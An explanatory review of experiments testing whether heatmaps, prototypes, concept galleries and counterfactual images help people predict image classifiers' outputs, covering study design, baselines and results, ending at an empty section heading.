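# Human-subject studies of whether model visualisations improve understanding

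## The visualisations and how understanding is measured

Model visualisations are pictures that researchers compute from a neural network to show what it relies on. The most common is the saliency map, or heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions of a photograph that supposedly influenced the output. In a typical experiment, researchers show the visualisation to one group of people but not another, then compare what the two groups know about the network.

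Experiments are necessary because a picture of a model's reasoning can look convincing without improving anyone's understanding. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that several standard heatmaps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a photograph and has no connection with any trained network. Ordinary viewers do not reliably notice when such a picture is uninformative. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas laid randomly placed blobs over portraits and presented them as the explanations of an age-guessing model. Asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, participants gave the blobs an average of 4.71 out of 7, compared with 5.37 for genuine heatmaps.

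### Image classifiers

Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Zeiler and Fergus studied a typical one in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It takes a colour image 224 pixels square and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. People usually call the highest probability the model's confidence, though a confident answer can be wrong.

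Several layers lie between the image and the scores. Each layer passes a set of small filters over the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at every position. "Unit" is the general word for a measurable element inside a network, such as a channel or a neuron (a single number in a channel). Training sets the filters automatically, and nobody assigns them meanings. Zeiler and Fergus had to visualise the units afterwards to find that some in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and some near the top responded to keyboards or whole dogs.

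### Heatmaps

The simplest heatmap comes from a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which each pixel has a fixed weight and the size of the weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient of the class score supplies the weights:

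$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the raw score for class $c$, $I_{ijk}$ is the value of the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ in colour channel $k$, and $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the heatmap at that pixel. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The map measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributed to the score. The experiments repeatedly use two refinements. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients accumulates them along a path from a blank image to the real one.

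*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with channels instead of pixels. It takes the last layer that still preserves positions in the image and computes how much the class score would change with each channel, averaged over all positions. That average is the channel's weight. The method multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the results, sets negative values to zero and stretches the resulting grid over the photograph. Its advantage is that the map depends on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covered the cat and the "dog" map the dog, while two finer-grained methods produced nearly the same picture for both classes. However, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which is too coarse to show whether the cat's stripes or its ears mattered.

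Another approach is to cover part of the image and measure how the model's output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture remained visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". *RISE* (2018) replaced the single square with a large number of random masks. Its heatmap is an average of the masks, each weighted by the model's confidence when only the unmasked parts are visible. RISE requires thousands of runs per image but no access to the inside of the network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied it with 4,000 masks to check methods that do need such access. With either the square or the masks, confidence may fall partly because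 the input is strange, since the network was not trained on half-covered photographs.

All of these methods explain a network after it has been trained, without being part of its computation. BagNet's heatmaps are part of how it classifies an image. The network collects evidence for each class from small regions of the image, maps that evidence, and predicts the class whose map has the highest sum. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested BagNet and three other methods on people.

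### Prototypes and concepts

Prototype models also build the explanation into the prediction, but they compare the image with examples. A prototype is a patch of a training image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. Given a new photograph, ProtoPNet measures the distance between each prototype and every patch, converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the best score for each prototype. It then adds up these scores, multiplied by learned weights, to get a total for each species. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, while the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. A related model, ProtoTree, arranges prototypes in a decision tree and tests at each branch whether one of them is present.

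A ProtoPNet explanation presents pairs of image patches as looking alike. But the network computes their similarity from internal activations, so the two patches in a pair may not look alike to a person.

Concept methods start from an idea that a person already has, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed one such method, TCAV. An analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations of one layer. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes whether moving the layer's activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's zebra score.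 The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would.

A random set of pictures also produces a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accepted a concept only if its scores consistently differed from 0.5.

A TCAV score is a number, but participants usually see a concept visualisation, which is a gallery of example images. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm to find the concepts by splitting one layer's activations into ten recurring patterns. They kept the five that correlated best with the model's output. Participants saw each pattern as two consecutive rows of five images, one row for its positive side and one for its negative, with the relevant regions highlighted. The patterns were unnamed, so participants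 had to work out what the images in each row had in common.

### Synthetic and altered images

Feature visualisation asks what kind of picture would excite a unit most. The method starts from random noise or a blank image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the unit's activation rises, a process known as activation maximisation. With the penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, the target is

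$$I^{*} = \arg\max_I \; a(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where $a(I)$ is the activation of the unit for image $I$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on extreme pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score of a whole class, and chose the raw score over the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of rival classes fall.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that without a constraint, the image is mostly high-frequency noise, which the unit responds to strongly but which never occurs in real photographs. Researchers suppress the noise by penalising fine detail, by requiring that the image still activate the unit after small shifts and rotations, or by using a second model that has learned what photographs look like. Using a second model produces the most realistic images, but they are also the most doubtful because the viewer cannot tell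 which parts came from the unit and which from the second model.

The alternative to optimising an image is to search a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most. Optimisation helps separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it in photographs, but a single optimised image can mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimised image for one unit seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When the article's method generated several deliberately different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The real images that activated the unit included one of a spoon.

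A counterfactual image is a version of an input altered just enough to change the model's output. Keeping the alteration visible and realistic is difficult, because pixel changes too faint for a person to see can also change a classifier's output. Most current methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds some noise to a photograph and then removes it, steering each step towards the target class while keeping the image close to the original. It also restricts the edits to the pixels with the largest classifier gradients, the top 5 per cent when the task is to add or remove a smile. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) instead lets the user switch named concepts on and off.

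Such images can quickly reveal an odd rule. In an example from *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), a classifier's answer changes from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens, but also when the person gains a beard. Here too, a separate generator may add its own details. Sixt and colleagues avoided this by using an invertible network, one that can run backwards. They moved an image's internal features in the direction that raises the class score, then ran the same network in reverse to produce the corresponding image.

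### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, researchers usually justified an explanation method by showing examples that looked sensible. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described this standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and set out three levels of evaluation to replace it.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers compute a score that stands in for the explanation's quality, most often for its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output. One common method deletes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Another replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies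 this test to a new architecture.

In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. This is cheaper than hiring specialists and allows larger samples. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking participants to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would change the output.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation while doing all or part of their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. This evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by other people help with the same task.

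Most papers on explanation methods report only computed scores, which are quick and easy to compute. Researchers have to test separately whether a better score means a better-informed person. Similarly, success on a simplified task with lay people does not establish that a radiologist would benefit.

### What a study can measure

Experiments with people also differ in what they count as success, and four outcomes need separating.

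In forward simulation, a participant predicts what the model will output for a given input. The correct answer is the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this task with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, and some groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images. No heatmaps were shown during the tests, because if a method simply encoded the answer in the heatmap, participants would score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

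In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same leak differently in an experiment with 200 people. They kept the heatmap on screen during the test but designed it to mark only where on a curve the decisive feature lay, so participants still had to see whether that feature was a peak or a valley.

Participants' prior knowledge can also inflate their scores. If a model recognises foxes well, anyone who recognises foxes can predict its answers well without understanding how it works. Colin and colleagues countered this in their fox task by choosing a set of images, half of which the model had misclassified.

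**Spotting a flaw.** Participants must notice that the model relies on something it should not, often a spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The best-known case is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. To create a flaw deliberately, Sixt and colleagues generated images of two abstract animals that differ in the position of their legs and made the animals' colour predictive as well. They then asked 240 participants which attributes were relevant to the model. The researchers knew the right answers because they could change one attribute at a time and watch the output.

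The wording of the question affects what a study measures. In one set of pilot studies, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so approval of a model is poor evidence that someone has missed its flaw. A study also has to report whether its participants were blinded, meaning they were not told which flaw to look for.

Some studies measure whether people make better decisions when a model advises them but they have the final say. Chu and colleagues, for example, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs and measured the error in years. Better decisions do not require understanding, because people can improve by copying a model that is usually right. They may also follow the model when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, so the better studies report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

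Researchers measure the **feeling of understanding** with rating scales for clarity, satisfaction or trust. Some measure trust through behaviour instead. Chu and colleagues, for example, used the distance between a participant's guess and the model's. Neither method shows whether the person has learned anything, as the ratings for random blobs illustrate. The feeling is still worth measuring because it affects what people do with a model, but it cannot replace the other outcomes.

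### Chance level, baseline and control

Scores need to be compared with what participants would achieve by guessing. Chance is 50 per cent with two equally common answers and 25 per cent in the main task of the *HIVE* experiments, in which Kim and colleagues asked participants to pick the correct prediction out of four. A score of 40 per cent is therefore somewhat better than guessing in *HIVE*, but worse than guessing when there are two answers. The answers must also be balanced, because if a model outputs "wolf" for 80 per cent of the test images, a participant who always answers "wolf" scores 80 per cent.

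Comparing scores with chance is more reliable for groups than for individuals. Baer and colleagues gave each person 20 test questions with two possible answers, and about a quarter of people who guess blindly will get 12 or more right. Some tasks, such as age guessing, have no chance level, and the natural reference for age guessing is the error that people make unaided.

Testing whether a visualisation helps requires a no-explanation baseline, a condition in which participants see the same inputs and outputs without the visualisation. Beating chance is not enough, because people also learn from watching a model's answers. In Colin and colleagues' task with two families of leaves, participants who never saw a heatmap predicted the model correctly 78.6 per cent of the time by the third session. In decision studies, baseline participants see the model's advice alone. Chu and colleagues' unaided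 participants missed the true age by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw the model's guess without a heatmap missed it by 8.4. Comparing heatmaps only with unaided people would therefore have attributed the benefit of the guess to the heatmaps.

Sixt and colleagues used a strong baseline of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the model's output from one class to the other. The groups with concept or counterfactual pictures saw the same number of images.

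A heatmap might beat even a fair baseline only because a coloured map makes people concentrate harder or look longer at each image, whatever the map shows. To rule this out, some studies include a control group that sees a meaningless heatmap. Chu and colleagues used random blobs, with the same colour scale and predictions as the real heatmaps. Colin and colleagues used a map of visually conspicuous regions, computed from the image without using the classifier. If a genuine heatmap beats the baseline but not the meaningless map, the study has found no evidence that the heatmap's content helped.

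In Colin and colleagues' three tasks the control group scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 times the baseline, so extra engagement could not account for the gains that some genuine heatmaps produced. They concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak, because two scores were only about 5 per cent below the baseline and the third was above it. Their control may also have given participants some useful information, since the conspicuous part of a photograph is often the object that the classifier uses. Random blobs are a better control in that respect, but participants may recognise them as nonsense and stop paying attention.

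## Predicting a model's output after studying heatmaps

*ConSim* (2025) divides a forward-simulation experiment into three phases, for both human and computer participants. Participants first read a description of the task, for example that a classifier sorts photographs into red foxes and kit foxes and sometimes makes mistakes. In the learning phase, they study photographs with the model's answer to each, and some participants also see heatmaps. In the evaluation phase, all participants see new photographs and predict the model's answer to each. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's answers.

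A heatmap can help in this design only if participants infer a rule from it that applies to other images, such as "the model outputs 'wolf' when there is snow". This is hard because each heatmap describes a single image, and participants must work out which highlighted features will affect the output for the next one.

### Answer leakage

Experimenters often remove the heatmaps before the test because the heatmap of a new image can reveal the model's answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an extreme hypothetical case in which the explanation for a bird detector always highlights the upper half of the image when the model detects a bird and the lower half when it does not. Anyone who noticed the pattern would predict every answer correctly. Ordinary heatmaps can also reveal the answer. If a photograph contains a cat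 and a dog, a Grad-CAM map for the model's chosen class will probably highlight one of them, and the participant only has to name that animal.

Im and colleagues also measured how much people gain when a heatmap reveals the correct response. Their participants, who had experience with machine learning, judged which of two bus-and-train detectors was more likely to be right about an image, or whether a detector would change its answer if part of the image were blurred. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time in both tasks. Some groups saw heatmaps only while learning, and others also saw them during the test. One kind of heatmap was an artificial "oracle", drawn by simple rules so that its pattern indicated the correct response.

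Participants who had the oracle on screen during the test were right 75.6 per cent of the time in the first task and 68.1 per cent in the second. People who never saw a heatmap were right 67.8 and 56.9 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, with margins of error of about ten points, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Surprisingly, even a map designed to reveal the answer did not produce near-perfect scores.

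Leaving the heatmaps on screen during the test changed how people approached it. Of those who had heatmaps only while learning, 38.9 per cent said they compared new images with similar examples. Of those who also had them during the test, fewer than 6 per cent said so, and some described only reading the map in front of them. A test with visible heatmaps therefore partly measures how people read one map, even when seeing the heatmaps does not raise their scores.

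### Early experiments

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a model for visual question answering, which takes a photograph and a written question and picks one of 1,000 answers. They recruited 280 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person was given one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, 50 for learning and 50 for the test. Some people predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Predicting the exact answer was harder because many of the photographs had nothing to do with the question and the model answered anyway.

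Participants predicted the model's output much better when they received feedback, meaning they learned the outcome after each practice prediction. In the right-or-wrong task, they scored 62.7 per cent without feedback and about 13 percentage points more with it. Always predicting "right" would have scored 58.3 per cent. In the exact-answer task, participants scored 21.3 per cent without feedback and 51.1 per cent with it. Always giving the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4 per cent.

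Explanations did not significantly change participants' scores, whatever their type or timing. The researchers tried a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, Grad-CAM, and the model's own attention map, which shows how heavily it weighted each region of the photograph and each word of the question. Some participants saw explanations in both phases, some only during learning, and some, who had received no feedback, only during the test. The 280 participants were spread over many conditions, so the study could have missed small effects.

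The heatmaps contained usable information about the model's failures. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted those failures with 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent when it received the question and ordinary image features. But the network learned from a large dataset, whereas people had 50 examples. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

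Heatmaps may also distract people from simple patterns. In Im and colleagues' blurring task, when the detector had found no bus or train in an image, it gave the same answer after the image was blurred. Among participants without heatmaps, 83.3 per cent mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One Grad-CAM user suggested instead that the model looked for streaks of similar colour.

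Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) did find a benefit from heatmaps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their 64 participants had technical backgrounds and predicted whether a network would label each of 14 photographs as containing a particular animal, either a cat or a horse. Each photograph came with 12 similar examples and the network's results for them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps, but only on the examples. The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a positive or negative share of it.

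Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples had no significant effect.

A participant who always predicted "yes" would have scored 71 per cent, so the 50 per cent expected from guessing is a low standard here. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, and missed it in the other four. Participants had some indication of this from the examples, in which the network had reported the animal nine times out of every 12. The heatmap group did better than the baseline group, but both scored lower than they would have by always answering "yes".

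The participants' mistakes suggest why. Across all the groups, they predicted 79.4 per cent of the correct detections but only 46.9 per cent of the false alarms and 36.7 per cent of the misses. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people who have no explanation expect a model to decide as they would themselves. Such people will do well when the model is right and badly when it is wrong. In the authors' own preregistered study, heatmaps helped participants to revise that expectation, according to a later summary by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*

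The heatmaps in the cat and horse study did affect what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9 per cent of the features they named were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 per cent without. But someone who knows that legs matter cannot tell from that alone how far the score will fall when grass hides them. Heatmaps also cannot mark properties of the whole photograph, such as blur or poor contrast. They were least useful for the animals the network had missed, because they highlighted hardly anything.

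### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people for three tasks and kept 723 after screening (242 for the first task, 240 for the second and 241 for the third). The screening included a quiz on the instructions, test questions whose answers were still on the screen, and a practice round in which people had to infer a simple rule from heatmaps. The results therefore come from attentive people who had already shown they could use a heatmap, which probably favours the heatmaps.

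Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps made by different methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. The baseline group saw no heatmaps, and the control group saw meaningless ones. In each of the three sessions, participants could look back at the five learning images during the test so that they did not have to rely on memory.

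The researchers summarised each method in a Utility score, which is in effect an average ratio:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the percentage of correct predictions in session $k$ by the people who studied a given kind of heatmap, and $b_k$ is the percentage for the baseline group. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. In the husky and wolf task, the Grad-CAM group scored 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent in the three sessions, and the baseline group scored 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, with a mean of 1.34.

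The table gives the Utility scores for all three tasks. An asterisk marks a group that did significantly better than the baseline.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
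| Meaningless map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

**Huskies and wolves.** The researchers had deliberately biased this classifier to rely on the background, following an earlier study of trust in models. It misclassified half of the images, so people who simply named the animal would score 50 per cent. Heatmaps suit this problem well because participants who see that the colour falls on the snow or grass and not on the animal know most of the rule. The Grad-CAM group's lead stayed at about 20 points in all three sessions, so the baseline group did not work out the rule from seeing more examples.

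**Leaves.** The second classifier distinguished two plant families that laypeople cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The gains were smaller than for huskies and wolves, but the Utility ratio exaggerates the difference. Because the baseline group was already right about 75 per cent of the time, perfect predictions would have earned a Utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.63 for huskies and wolves. The best method removed about 39 per cent of the baseline group's errors on leaves and 54 per cent on huskies and wolves. On leaves, the plain gradient's lead over the baseline group shrank from 13 points in the first session to 4 in the third, so heatmaps may mainly have helped people learn sooner what they would have learned anyway.

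The plain gradient was among the weakest methods on huskies and wolves and among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains the difference. A large area of snow appears as scattered dots on a gradient map but as a clear patch under Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM blurs fine features such as veins and leaf edges, which the gradient can trace. If this is right, someone choosing a heatmap method would need to know roughly what kind of feature the model uses, which is often what they want the heatmap to show them.

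For the third task, the researchers used a standard ImageNet classifier and two classes it often confused, red fox and kit fox. They again balanced its right and wrong answers. No method beat the baseline. The baseline group scored 58.8, 62.2 and 58.8 per cent, so its participants had learned little about the classifier and did not improve with more examples.

### Where the evidence lies and what it is

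Colin and colleagues looked into why heatmaps did not help with the fox images. The fox heatmaps scored no worse on the usual computed measures of faithfulness, and they were no more complex, as measured by how far the image files could be compressed. The researchers proposed that heatmaps in general are limited because they show where in the image the decisive evidence is but not what it consists of. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether the classifier responds to their length, their colour or how pointed they are. Location is enough for snow and grass because the two backgrounds look different.

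To test this account, the researchers cut out the regions that each method ranked as most important and scored how similar the regions from the two classes looked, using a computed metric that approximates human judgements. Similarity scores were higher for the foxes (0.378 to 0.41) than for the huskies and wolves (0.241 to 0.309) for all six methods. Across methods and tasks, greater similarity went with lower Utility. The researchers suggested that heatmaps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity.

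The leaf task is evidence against a simple threshold, because integrated gradients gave a significant benefit there despite scoring 0.411, slightly higher than any method scored on the fox task. The correlation also rests on only three tasks, which differ in many other ways. The fox task may have been too hard for another reason, for example because no short rule describes the classifier's mistakes, or because 15 learning images were too few for participants to find one.

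*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test by giving people the missing information on the same three tasks. Its method takes many small crops from the images of a class, runs them through the network and splits the activations into a few recurring patterns. Participants see each pattern as a gallery of the crops that express it most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it occurs in a particular image. If heatmaps fall short because people cannot tell what the highlighted region contributes, these concept visualisations should help most with the foxes.

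Galleries with location maps helped most with the huskies and wolves, where ordinary heatmaps already worked. Participants scored 90.6, 97.3 and 95.5 per cent, for a Utility of 1.53. Utility was 1.15 on leaves, barely above that of the best heatmaps, and 0.87 on foxes, below that of meaningless heatmaps. Galleries without the location maps had almost the same Utility on foxes, 0.88. Fel and colleagues compared these groups with the original study's baseline figures, so differences between the two sets of participants may have affected the results.

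The account's clearest prediction was about the foxes, and it failed. Its defenders could reply that the galleries also lacked the right information, since a row of cropped ears shows that ears matter but leaves the viewer to guess which property of the ears the network uses. That reply would save the account but make it harder to test.

Qi and colleagues suggest that it may also matter whether the heatmap shows people anything they would not have assumed. They tested 68 people on a network that draws boxes around vehicles in driving scenes. In one task, participants marked the vehicles they thought the network would find and the objects it would mistake for vehicles. In the other, they judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output. They did both tasks before and after a learning phase, in which everyone saw the network's hits, misses and false alarms and one group also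 saw heatmaps.

After learning, participants were better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering a part, but no better at predicting which vehicles the network would miss. Heatmaps made no significant difference to any of these results. The researchers also used eye tracking to map where participants looked, and found that people were already looking at the parts of the image that the network used. Deleting the regions people looked at most lowered the network's confidence about as much as deleting the regions its heatmaps ranked highest.

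This would also explain much of the pattern in the three earlier tasks. Most people would not expect a classifier of huskies and wolves to depend on the background, and they would not know where to look on an unfamiliar leaf, but they would look at a fox's head anyway. However, those tasks were not designed to test this idea, and it does not explain why concept galleries also failed on the foxes.

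### Studies since 2025

Researchers still use forward simulation, but recent studies often apply it to data other than images. Baer and colleagues used it with curves, as described above, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) used it with 340 people and a model that classifies cases from lists of attributes. Most evidence on image heatmaps still comes from the experiments of 2018 to 2024, which used classifiers that are now several generations old.

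Among recent image studies, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people can predict a model's output. Each of 166 graduates in information and communication technology saw one of three kinds of heatmap and estimated a classifier's accuracy as a percentage. The Grad-CAM group did best, ahead of groups that saw LIME, which marks whole segments of the image, or guided backpropagation, which mostly traces edges. Percentage estimates have no natural chance level and the study had no group without heatmaps, so it ranks the three methods but cannot show that any of them is better than no heatmap.

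Other recent experiments keep the visualisation on screen and ask people to interpret it. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants looked at a heatmap beside a masked image and named the object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which one the model was focusing on. These tasks show whether a map conveys a class clearly, but they do not require participants to learn anything about how the model will treat the next image. They come close to measuring answer leakage itself.

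*SketchXplain* (2026) explains a classifier of facial expressions with line drawings that emphasise the relevant muscle movements. After screening, 176 participants saw drawings, heatmaps or photographs for between a thirtieth and a sixth of a second and chose which of six expressions the picture conveyed. The paper notes that this measures communication, which is not the same as predicting the model. At the shortest exposure, participants' answers matched the classifier's label significantly more often for the explanatory sketches than for the original photographs. The same was true of plain outlines traced from the face without reference to the classifier's reasoning, so a picture can evidently do well in this test while containing no information about the model. Heatmaps without the photograph underneath were the only pictures that did not become easier to interpret with longer viewing.

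Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of recruiting people by having a language model play the participant, as *ConSim* does for text classifiers. The language model receives the examples and explanations, then predicts the classifier's output for new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested this approach with several open language models and found that adding explanations changed their scores little. Much of what they predicted depended on the classification task and their own prior tendencies rather than on the explanations. The same problem arises with people when they can recognise the fox in an image and predict the label without using the heatmap.

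## Whether more accurate heatmaps teach people more

Researchers compare heatmap methods using computed scores, which matter to users only if more accurate heatmaps also help people understand the model better. Few experiments have tested this directly. When people learn little from a heatmap, it may have highlighted the wrong part of the input, or they may have been unable to work out what the correct highlighting implied.

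### Pictures and captions

In an early experiment in the TCAV paper, Kim and colleagues trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a one-word caption at the bottom. For one network the caption always matched the photograph, and for another they replaced it with a random word every time. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture rather than the caption.

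They then showed heatmaps of these two networks to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two heatmap methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, participants looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network and how confident they felt.

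People who saw the heatmaps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. Yet people who saw heatmaps of the network trained with matching captions thought the caption mattered more, and those who saw the other network's heatmaps perceived no clear difference. Participants were "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

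Whenever one heatmap method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so the heatmaps themselves probably caused at least some of the errors. But Kim and colleagues did not measure how faithful each heatmap was, and people may also have misread faithful ones. Colour scattered over a whole cab, for example, is harder to add up by eye than the same amount concentrated on a caption. TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on, but the participants never saw them, so the experiment does not show whether people would have learned more from them.

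### Heatmaps with known errors

To test whether accuracy itself matters, an experimenter has to vary a heatmap's accuracy and keep everything else about it the same. This is nearly impossible with a real network, because nobody knows exactly what its correct heatmap is. Baer and colleagues therefore simulated both the data and the model. They generated random curves of 200 points and added a peak or a valley 30 points wide somewhere in each. The simulated model put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The random curves already had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly find the added one without a heatmap.

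The researchers centred the fully correct heatmap on those 30 points. They made less accurate versions by sliding it sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the decisive region. The 85 per cent version was shifted by four or five points. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing to every version to make it look like a real method's output.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one accuracy level. They predicted the model's class for 20 curves, learning the answer after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. Both classes were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50 per cent. The table shows the results for the second 20 curves and how many participants could describe the model's rule afterwards.

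| Overlap with the decisive region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Baer and colleagues compared the groups with pairs of statistical tests. They used one test in each pair to check whether the less accurate heatmap lowered people's scores. A small study can miss a real drop, so they used the other to check whether the data could rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more, which is two extra mistakes in 20 questions. Together, the tests can show that accuracy matters, that any drop is too small to be important, or that the study is inconclusive.

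Compared with 100 per cent overlap, scores were significantly lower at 70 per cent (by 14.6 points) and at 55 per cent (by 16.5 points). At 85 per cent the estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the result was inconclusive because the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Scores fell by a significant 8.1 points from 85 to 70 per cent. They fell by only 1.9 points from 70 to 55 per cent, and the second test ruled out a drop of 10 points.

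The researchers interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors do no more damage. The lack of a drop at the bottom is weak evidence for a threshold, though, because the 70 per cent group scored only 4.4 points above chance, so a drop of 10 points was hardly possible. The first two drops were also similar in size, but only one was significant. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit the figures about as well.

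### Learning the rule or not learning it

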